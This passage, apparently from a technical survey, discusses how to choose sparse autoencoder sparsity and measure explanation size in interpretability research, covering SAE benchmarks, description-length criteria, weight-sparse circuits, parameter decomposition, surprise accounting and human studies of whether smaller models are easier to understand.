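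An L0 of 18 was too high and also produced mixed latents, but many latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the right features, but those that started at 2 did not fully learn them.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions are more alike, so they compute the average absolute cosine between all pairs of dictionary directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the L0 at which SAEs best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

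The evidence for the language model is weaker than for the artificial data, because the artificial data was built from a fixed list of features, while a real model may have no single correct list. Depending on the purpose, "starts with L" might count as one feature or two, and that choice can change the true L0.

### Do better scores make an SAE more useful?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They evaluated each SAE in eight ways, including loss recovered, absorption and how well another language model could describe the latents. They also tested whether single latents detect known concepts and whether changing a few latents has only the intended effect. In one test, they changed latents to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, then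 checked whether it still associated Paris with the French language.

The plot of L0 against reconstruction didn't reliably predict the other results. Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct the activations at several dictionary sizes, did so less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. But they did best on five of the eight measures, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200. On some measures, they and similar designs led by 30% to 40%. In one test, the Matryoshka advantage didn't appear in the smaller model.

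Wider dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, but they worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The best L0 depended on the task. A lower L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret, while two of the tests that change latents gave better scores at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They argue that combining the eight measures into one score would require arbitrary weights.

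In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. They measured steering by having a separate judge rate whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

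Over all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between the two scores was 0.298. This means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| L0 (approximate) | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each column covers only 15 SAEs, and only the value for an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that interpretability does harm in dense SAEs.

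Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's next-word predictions when amplified. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but τ fell to about zero. One likely reason is that the interpretability score is based on the inputs that activate a latent, while steering depends on the latent's effect on the output. Steering is only one use of SAEs, so the study doesn't show that interpretability is unimportant for other uses.

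### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing SAEs by description length instead of L0. They treat an SAE as a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the dictionary once and then the active latents for each input. If each active value takes B bits and the dictionary has D latents, the codelength per input is at most about

L0 × (B + log2 D)

because the receiver needs log2 D bits to identify each active latent. They call the SAE with the shortest codelength for a given reconstruction error an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle.

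For a public SAE trained on GPT-2, L0 is 65 and D is 25,000. With 7 bits for each value and log₂(25,000) ≈ 14.6 bits to identify each active feature, the SAE's code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance.

At the other extreme, each of the 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) could have its own latent. L0 would be 1, but identifying the active latent would take almost 2,000 bits. The formula gives a total of about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, the result of multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. By either figure, this dictionary needs more bits than the SAE with an L0 of 65.

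The formula penalises very wide dictionaries because doubling D adds one bit for each active latent. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 latents would add 65 bits per input, so the wider dictionary would need about three fewer active latents per input to offset the increase. Judged by L0 alone, the wider dictionary would be better with even one fewer.

This calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because a large dataset spreads them over many inputs. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary takes about 134 million bits, as much as the latents for 96,000 tokens. That is negligible for a dataset of hundreds of millions of tokens, but not for a small one. A dictionary with a latent for every possible text would take far too many bits to ignore. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) accounts for the dictionary's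 size by adding a penalty for every dictionary direction in use.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST by training SAEs of different widths on the digit images instead of a network's activations. They rounded each active value to about 5 bits and compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned dots and small fragments. Very wide ones with a low L0 learned almost complete digits, much like the training images. A dictionary between these extremes had the shortest codelength, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. The researchers judged the latents by eye, and the images were much simpler than a language model's activations.

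Minimising description length can also prevent some useless splitting. If we ignore its strength, a latent that is active with probability p takes −p·log2 p − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p) bits per input. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is active on half of inputs. Separate latents for A and B take 1 bit each, or 2 bits in total. Latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" take 0.81 bits each, or 2.43 in total, so the split dictionary has a longer description despite its lower L0. But if both features were active together on 45% of inputs and each was active alone on 5%, the split dictionary would take only 1.57 bits, and minimising description length would favour a latent for the combination.

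These results depend on encoding each latent separately. In the toy model of absorption, separate latents for the general and the specific feature take 1.10 bits, while the absorbed version takes 1.01, so minimizing description length also favors absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code that transmits the specific feature only when the general one is active. This takes 0.99 bits, slightly less than the absorbed version.

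Minimizing description length doesn't prevent mixing either. In the test with 50 features, the mixed dictionary reached an error of 2.73 with 5 active latents. The true features would need more than 5 to match that error, so the mixed dictionary has the shorter code at a tolerance of 2.73. A stricter tolerance could reverse this, which makes the choice of tolerance as important for MDL-SAEs as the choice of L0 is for ordinary SAEs.

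The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs and then choosing between them. Ayonrinde and colleagues left adding codelength to the training loss for future work. Some of the *SAEBench* researchers explored description length as a way to evaluate SAEs, but it isn't one of the benchmark's eight measures.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applied the description length criterion to DINOv3, a large image model. It compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose latents activate in blocks, so that a concept can occupy several dimensions. At the same reconstruction error, the block dictionaries needed fewer bits at every width and level of sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four latents needed the fewest. This shows that description length can be used to compare designs for which L0 has different meanings.

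## The size of an explanation, and whether people understand smaller ones better

Sparse activations give a person fewer features to look up for one input, but understanding how a network reaches its output also requires following the calculation. The obvious measure of this work is the size of the explanation, such as the number of rules, weights or connections in it. Researchers usually assume that people understand smaller explanations better, but they have tested this for only some kinds of explanation and some tasks.

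### Trees, rules and coefficients

A decision tree applies one test at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The test results on the way to a leaf form a rule, so a tree has as many rules as leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) lists the number of leaves, the number of nodes and the depth (the length of the longest path) among the main measures of a tree's complexity. For linear rules, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, the usual measure is the number of non-zero weights.

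| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Depth | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average questions per prediction | 1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Non-zero coefficients in a linear rule | 1 | no linear rule exists | 4 |

C has the deepest tree, but B's tree is larger and takes longer to use. Half of all strings have x5 = 0, and C's tree needs only one question for those.

A person can check a single decision made by a decision tree by reading one path through it, without reading the whole tree. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) points out that a path in a tree of depth d has at most d questions, while the whole tree can have up to 2^d − 1. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, and every curve contributes to every prediction, so explaining one decision takes as much work as explaining the whole model.

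The format also affects the count. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that any tree can be converted to a set of rules of limited length, but a short set of rules may need a much deeper tree. The earlier example, "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6) or (x7 and x8)", has four rules and eight conditions when written as a set of rules, but a tree that checks the pairs in turn has 31 leaves.

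A tree can also become smaller because its nodes become more complicated. Suppose a rule applies from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 4 to 6 in the afternoon. An ordinary tree needs four nodes to check the time, but a tree whose nodes can contain a curve needs only one. *Literati* (2026) argues that such compact trees give people a realistic chance of working out predictions by hand. That is plausible, but in this example a person still has to compare the time with the same four thresholds.

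Even trees of the same depth can differ in difficulty. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), AI agents tried to recover the hidden decision rules of 80 models. The best one-input rule became less accurate as the true tree got deeper, but depth did not fully account for how complex the rules were. B and C show how this can happen. B's tree has a depth of only 3, but no single bit predicts B better than chance. C's tree has a depth of 4, yet "always 0" is right 94% of the time.

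### Pruning a network to a circuit

A large language model has no short decision tree, so researchers look for a small circuit that performs one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with two possible continuations. One task, for example, was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. They found a circuit for each task in four steps:

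1. They gave every node in the network an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number.
2. When a switch was off, they fixed the node at its average activation over ordinary training text, so it no longer responded to the input.
3. They trained the switches to lower both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on.
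4. They kept the smallest set of nodes with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

The size of the circuit is its number of edges, the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

Gao and colleagues compared ordinary, dense transformers with weight-sparse ones, which they trained by setting all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero after every step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. When a sparse and a dense model predicted ordinary code about equally well, the circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller. When they fixed a circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the network alone, the model did much worse on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

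The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second, and the model uses that type to choose the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close one or two square brackets at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on very long nested lists because their length would dilute this average, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that people understand a circuit than the circuit's size is.

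With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. However, describing where those weights are takes more bits in a larger model, because there are more possible positions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changes to an understandable part of the sparse model could be carried over to the dense model, but their results are preliminary.

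The 16-fold difference depends partly on the choice of nodes. A dense model may perform a simple calculation along directions that involve many neurons, and counting connections between single neurons makes that calculation look large. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. Knowing the task also helped. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

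### Explaining single weights

A weight with a clear role in one circuit may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a description of when a single weight matters holds across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a small program that picks out positions in a text. To score a rule, they restored the weight only at the positions the rule picked out, and then only at the other positions.

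Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only at the positions a rule picks out brings the loss back to 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions brings the loss to 2.09, those positions account for 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75% and picks out no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a rule that picks out every position would get a perfect score.

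| Model | Scored on the text used to write the rule | Scored on new text | Reliably above the threshold on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the non-zero weights sampled. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12% to 31% for sparse models. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. The two story models share an architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that weight sparsity makes single weights easier to describe.

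Still, most non-zero weights failed the strictest test even in the sparse models. The rules that passed describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it does in those cases. They can also be long, because the instructions were to cover the affected passages, not to write elegant rules. A list of particular words can pass as easily as a general pattern.

### Splitting the weights into parts

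In a dense network, single weights are poor units of explanation. Parameter decomposition is meant to find better ones by writing the weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that each input needs only a few simple parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but the paper suggests that a single direction in the space of all weights represents it. Removing that direction should change the output only for inputs where the network uses the fact.

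Their method tries to shorten the description of the parts that the network uses on each input. It trains the parts to meet three conditions:

- All the parts together add up to the original weights.
- The few parts selected for an input reproduce the network's output on it.
- The selected parts have a low total rank, added up over all their weight tables.

A table of low rank has a shorter description. A 768-by-768 table has 589,824 entries, but if its rank is one, 1,536 numbers are enough to describe it, because each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Braun and colleagues recovered the right parts, with a small error, in three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew.

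In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Every part now has rank one. A second network estimates how important each part is for each word or word fragment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant parts by varying amounts and penalises any change in the output. Some of these amounts are random, and others are chosen to do as much damage as possible.

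Without the adversary, someone could cheat by inventing a separate part for every text in the training data, each of which reproduces the right output when all the others are off. This is similar to giving an SAE a latent for every possible text. The adversary prevents this by turning unimportant parts back on in any combination, which makes the invented parts interfere with each other and changes the output.

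A part of rank one can still combine two unrelated mechanisms, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequent use. Ignoring some refinements, a part used n times in a batch of text contributes

n · log2(1 + n)

to the penalty. A part used 500 times contributes about 4,480, whereas two parts used 250 times each contribute about 3,990 together. Training therefore has a reason to separate the mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues settled on this formula mainly by trial and error, but they also offer a description-length argument for the logarithm. An error in a frequently used part affects more outputs, so that part needs more bits of precision.

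After training, 9,972 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) at each position in a text. The table shows how well it predicted new text with different parts removed. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
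| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 parts give a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model reached 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the 205 parts leave out much of what it learned later.

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times that of the main experiment, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This contrasts with the feature splitting seen in SAEs. The researchers also compared their parts with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate the layers of another network. With the usual training methods, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

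Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a calculation may need a long description even when the weights it uses have a short one. Two simple parts can interact in complicated ways when their outputs pass through the same non-linear step. They know of no general measure of how simple a part's computation is, so rank and frequency are only proxies for that simplicity.

### The size of an incomplete explanation

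An explanation can always be made smaller by leaving something out. The table gives the smallest decision tree that predicts A, B or C with a required accuracy over all 256 strings.

| Required accuracy | Leaves for A | Leaves for B | Leaves for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 100% | 2 | 8 | 5 |

At a required accuracy of 50%, a constant answer is enough for all three features. At 90%, C has the smallest tree, and at 100%, A does. A leaf count is therefore meaningless unless it is reported with the required accuracy.

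The same problem affects explanations of language models. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest parts of a model that still predicted "her" after "The princess lost" with all the other parts off. They found six, which formed two readable pathways. One carried the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other recognised a verb likely to come before a pronoun. The probability of "her" rose from 0.586 in the full model to 0.895 with only these six parts.

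The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they don't explain why the full model gives it a probability of only 0.586. When an adversary partly restored the parts left out of the explanation as irrelevant, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account found an explanation with 150 parts, and the adversary then lowered the probability only to 0.443. The prediction's explanation therefore has six parts or 150, depending on the test of faithfulness.

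Bushnaq and colleagues think that this problem affects much of the research on circuits, because most searches for circuits don't use an adversary. The circuits of Gao and colleagues could be too small for the same reason, since pruning only required them to work when all the other nodes were fixed at their averages. But a test with an unlimited adversary would be too strict, because the adversary could combine many tiny, normally harmless effects until they changed the output, and almost every part would then count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to hold under the changes that people might realistically make to the model.

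#### Charging for surprise

Instead of fixing the required accuracy, one can add the cost of whatever the explanation leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does this with surprise accounting, which works much like a two-part code:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the coincidences that the explanation points out, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those coincidences.

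ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* analyzes a circuit of logic gates with eight true/false inputs. The circuit has two halves that receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
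| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate makes 256 "true" outputs much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and, by itself, removes barely more than 15 bits of surprise. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, however, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One of them must therefore be "true", so the 256 outputs are no longer surprising.

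Surprise accounting can also favour a long explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a list of those facts may have the lowest total surprise, which would make it the best explanation available. An explanation can also be heuristic, meaning that it assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out. ARC considers proofs impractical for large networks because a proof must rule out every possible interaction between parts, including accidental ones.

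The number of bits depends on the probabilities assumed beforehand. ARC's example treats AND and OR as equally likely, so noticing that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit. If 90% of gates were ORs, it would take only 0.15 bits. For a real neural network, someone would have to choose these probabilities for millions of weights. The example is small enough to work through by hand, but ARC was still designing algorithms to find such explanations automatically.

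#### Setting a limit on the error

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also start from a sum of two codelengths, one for the explanation and one for the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour. They then look for the least complex explanation whose error is within a limit set by the user, rather than minimising the sum.

The limit applies to each part of the model as well as to the whole. Someone who has only the explanation of a part must be able to work out approximately what that part does. This rules out empty descriptions, such as "a mathematical function", and explanations that get the final answer right for the wrong reasons.

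A fixed error limit and surprise accounting can lead to different explanations. If a user accepts errors on 10% of strings, "C is nearly always 0" is within the limit, and no explanation can be shorter than a constant answer. Under surprise accounting, the same statement leaves about 0.34 bits unexplained per string, or 86 bits over all 256. The exact rule took 10 bits in one of the toy languages used earlier, so its total would be lower. A fixed limit suits someone who knows how much error they can tolerate. Surprise accounting needs no such limit, but it favors detailed explanations more as the number of cases grows.

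Gauderis and colleagues divide the complexity of an explanation into the bits needed to describe the parts and their connections, and the bits needed to relate the parts to human concepts. By their parsimony criterion, a shorter description of the parts and connections improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to relating the parts to human concepts. Suppose a new way of dividing a network shortens the description from 1,000 bits to 700, but the new parts take 400 more bits to relate to human concepts. The whole explanation is then 100 bits longer.

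Nobody knows how to count the bits of interpretation, because they depend on what a person already understands. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret. Their paper doesn't show that any particular code has this property, because that would require tests with people and the paper contains no experiments.

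### Predicting the price of an apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. Its 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York City with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The rounded predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

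In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to one of these four versions or to a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

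People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. This supports using the number of inputs to measure how easily people can simulate a linear model (work out its output themselves) when they can see its coefficients. But these people didn't follow the model's advice significantly more closely than the others did, even though the model was usually more accurate than they were.

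People who saw the coefficients were also worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments. The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the American median and had similar results. In the third, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The fourth experiment used the original design, but some people also saw a message pointing out the unusual apartments. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

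These results suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. A later analysis of the first two experiments fits this explanation: people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at simulating the model, following its advice and predicting prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparisons. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and experts who use a model every day might cope better with the detail.

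### Rules, operations and sparse layers

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people could use decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Participants worked out what the rules would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether changing an input would change it. The experiments varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts they defined, and how often the same terms appeared. More complicated rules generally took people longer to use. New concepts slowed them down the most and repeated terms the least, and this pattern held across the three tasks and two subject areas. The effects on accuracy were less consistent.

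Suppose a set of rules defines "high risk" as "over 60 and a smoker" and then uses "high risk" in three places. The definition shortens the rules, but a reader has to remember what it means. Spelling out the conditions each time makes the rules longer but may make them quicker to use. Counting rules or conditions would miss most of this difference in ease of use.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) instead counted the operations a person must perform to run a model on one input. They asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions (linear models that predict probabilities) and small neural networks, and then to predict what would happen if an input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. People did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural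 networks, consistent with the usual view that those models are easier to interpret.

An operation count applies to different kinds of models, whereas the number of leaves applies only to trees. It also shows why a large tree can be easy to use, since a person answers only the questions on one path. The tree for C takes 1.9 questions on average and the tree for B takes 3, so by this measure people should find the tree for C easier to use, although its greater depth suggests the opposite.

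Experiments on larger networks usually simplify only part of the calculation. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Madry, 2021) replaced the final layer of trained networks with a sparse one, so that each category depended on only a few features. People could predict the outputs better from the sparse layer than from a dense one. This supports using the number of non-zero coefficients to measure that layer's simplicity, but the layers that produce the features remain unexplained.

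*ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to predict what a decision tree would do in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded their accuracy, response times and trust. They all saw the same tree, so the study can't test whether people would do better with a smaller one.

### Understanding and acceptance

People may find a longer explanation more convincing even if it takes more work to apply. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* tests this using about 3,000 judgements from an online study in which people compared rules of different lengths. It found no strong preference for shorter rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some subject areas.

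Longer rules may seem more plausible because their extra conditions make them sound more specific. For example, "Cities with a university have a high quality of life" may seem less plausible than "Cities with a university, low crime and good public transport have a high quality of life". The longer rule covers fewer cities, but it gives more reasons to expect the result.

The same paper collects earlier experiments with conflicting results. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. Allahyari and Lavesson reported the same year that users tended to judge larger models more understandable. The first study tested whether people could use the models, while the second asked for their opinion of them. Someone can find a detailed explanation satisfying and still make mistakes when applying it.

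### Which sizes the experiments support

The evidence that smaller explanations help people is strongest for simulation, where someone works out a model's output by hand. For this task, a linear model they can see should have few inputs, and any model should need few operations. For rules, the number of new concepts matters as well as the length, at least when speed is important. A tree's depth and number of leaves are less direct measures, since most predictions may use only a small part of the tree.

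These results don't carry over to other uses of an explanation. People didn't follow a model's good advice more closely when it used fewer inputs, and they didn't reliably find shorter rules more plausible. Warnings about unusual cases helped people catch a model's mistakes more than seeing how the model worked did. A hospital that wants doctors to notice wrong predictions may therefore gain more from such warnings than from a smaller model.

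The experiments also don't show whether people understand a network better when its circuit has fewer edges or its decomposition uses fewer parts. The participants worked with models small enough to run by hand, or with only the last layer of a larger one. Gao and colleagues used a small circuit to make a correct prediction about long lists, which shows that researchers can learn something useful from one, but they chose that circuit because it looked simple. A fair test would give people equally faithful circuits of different sizes and ask them to predict what the network does on new inputs.
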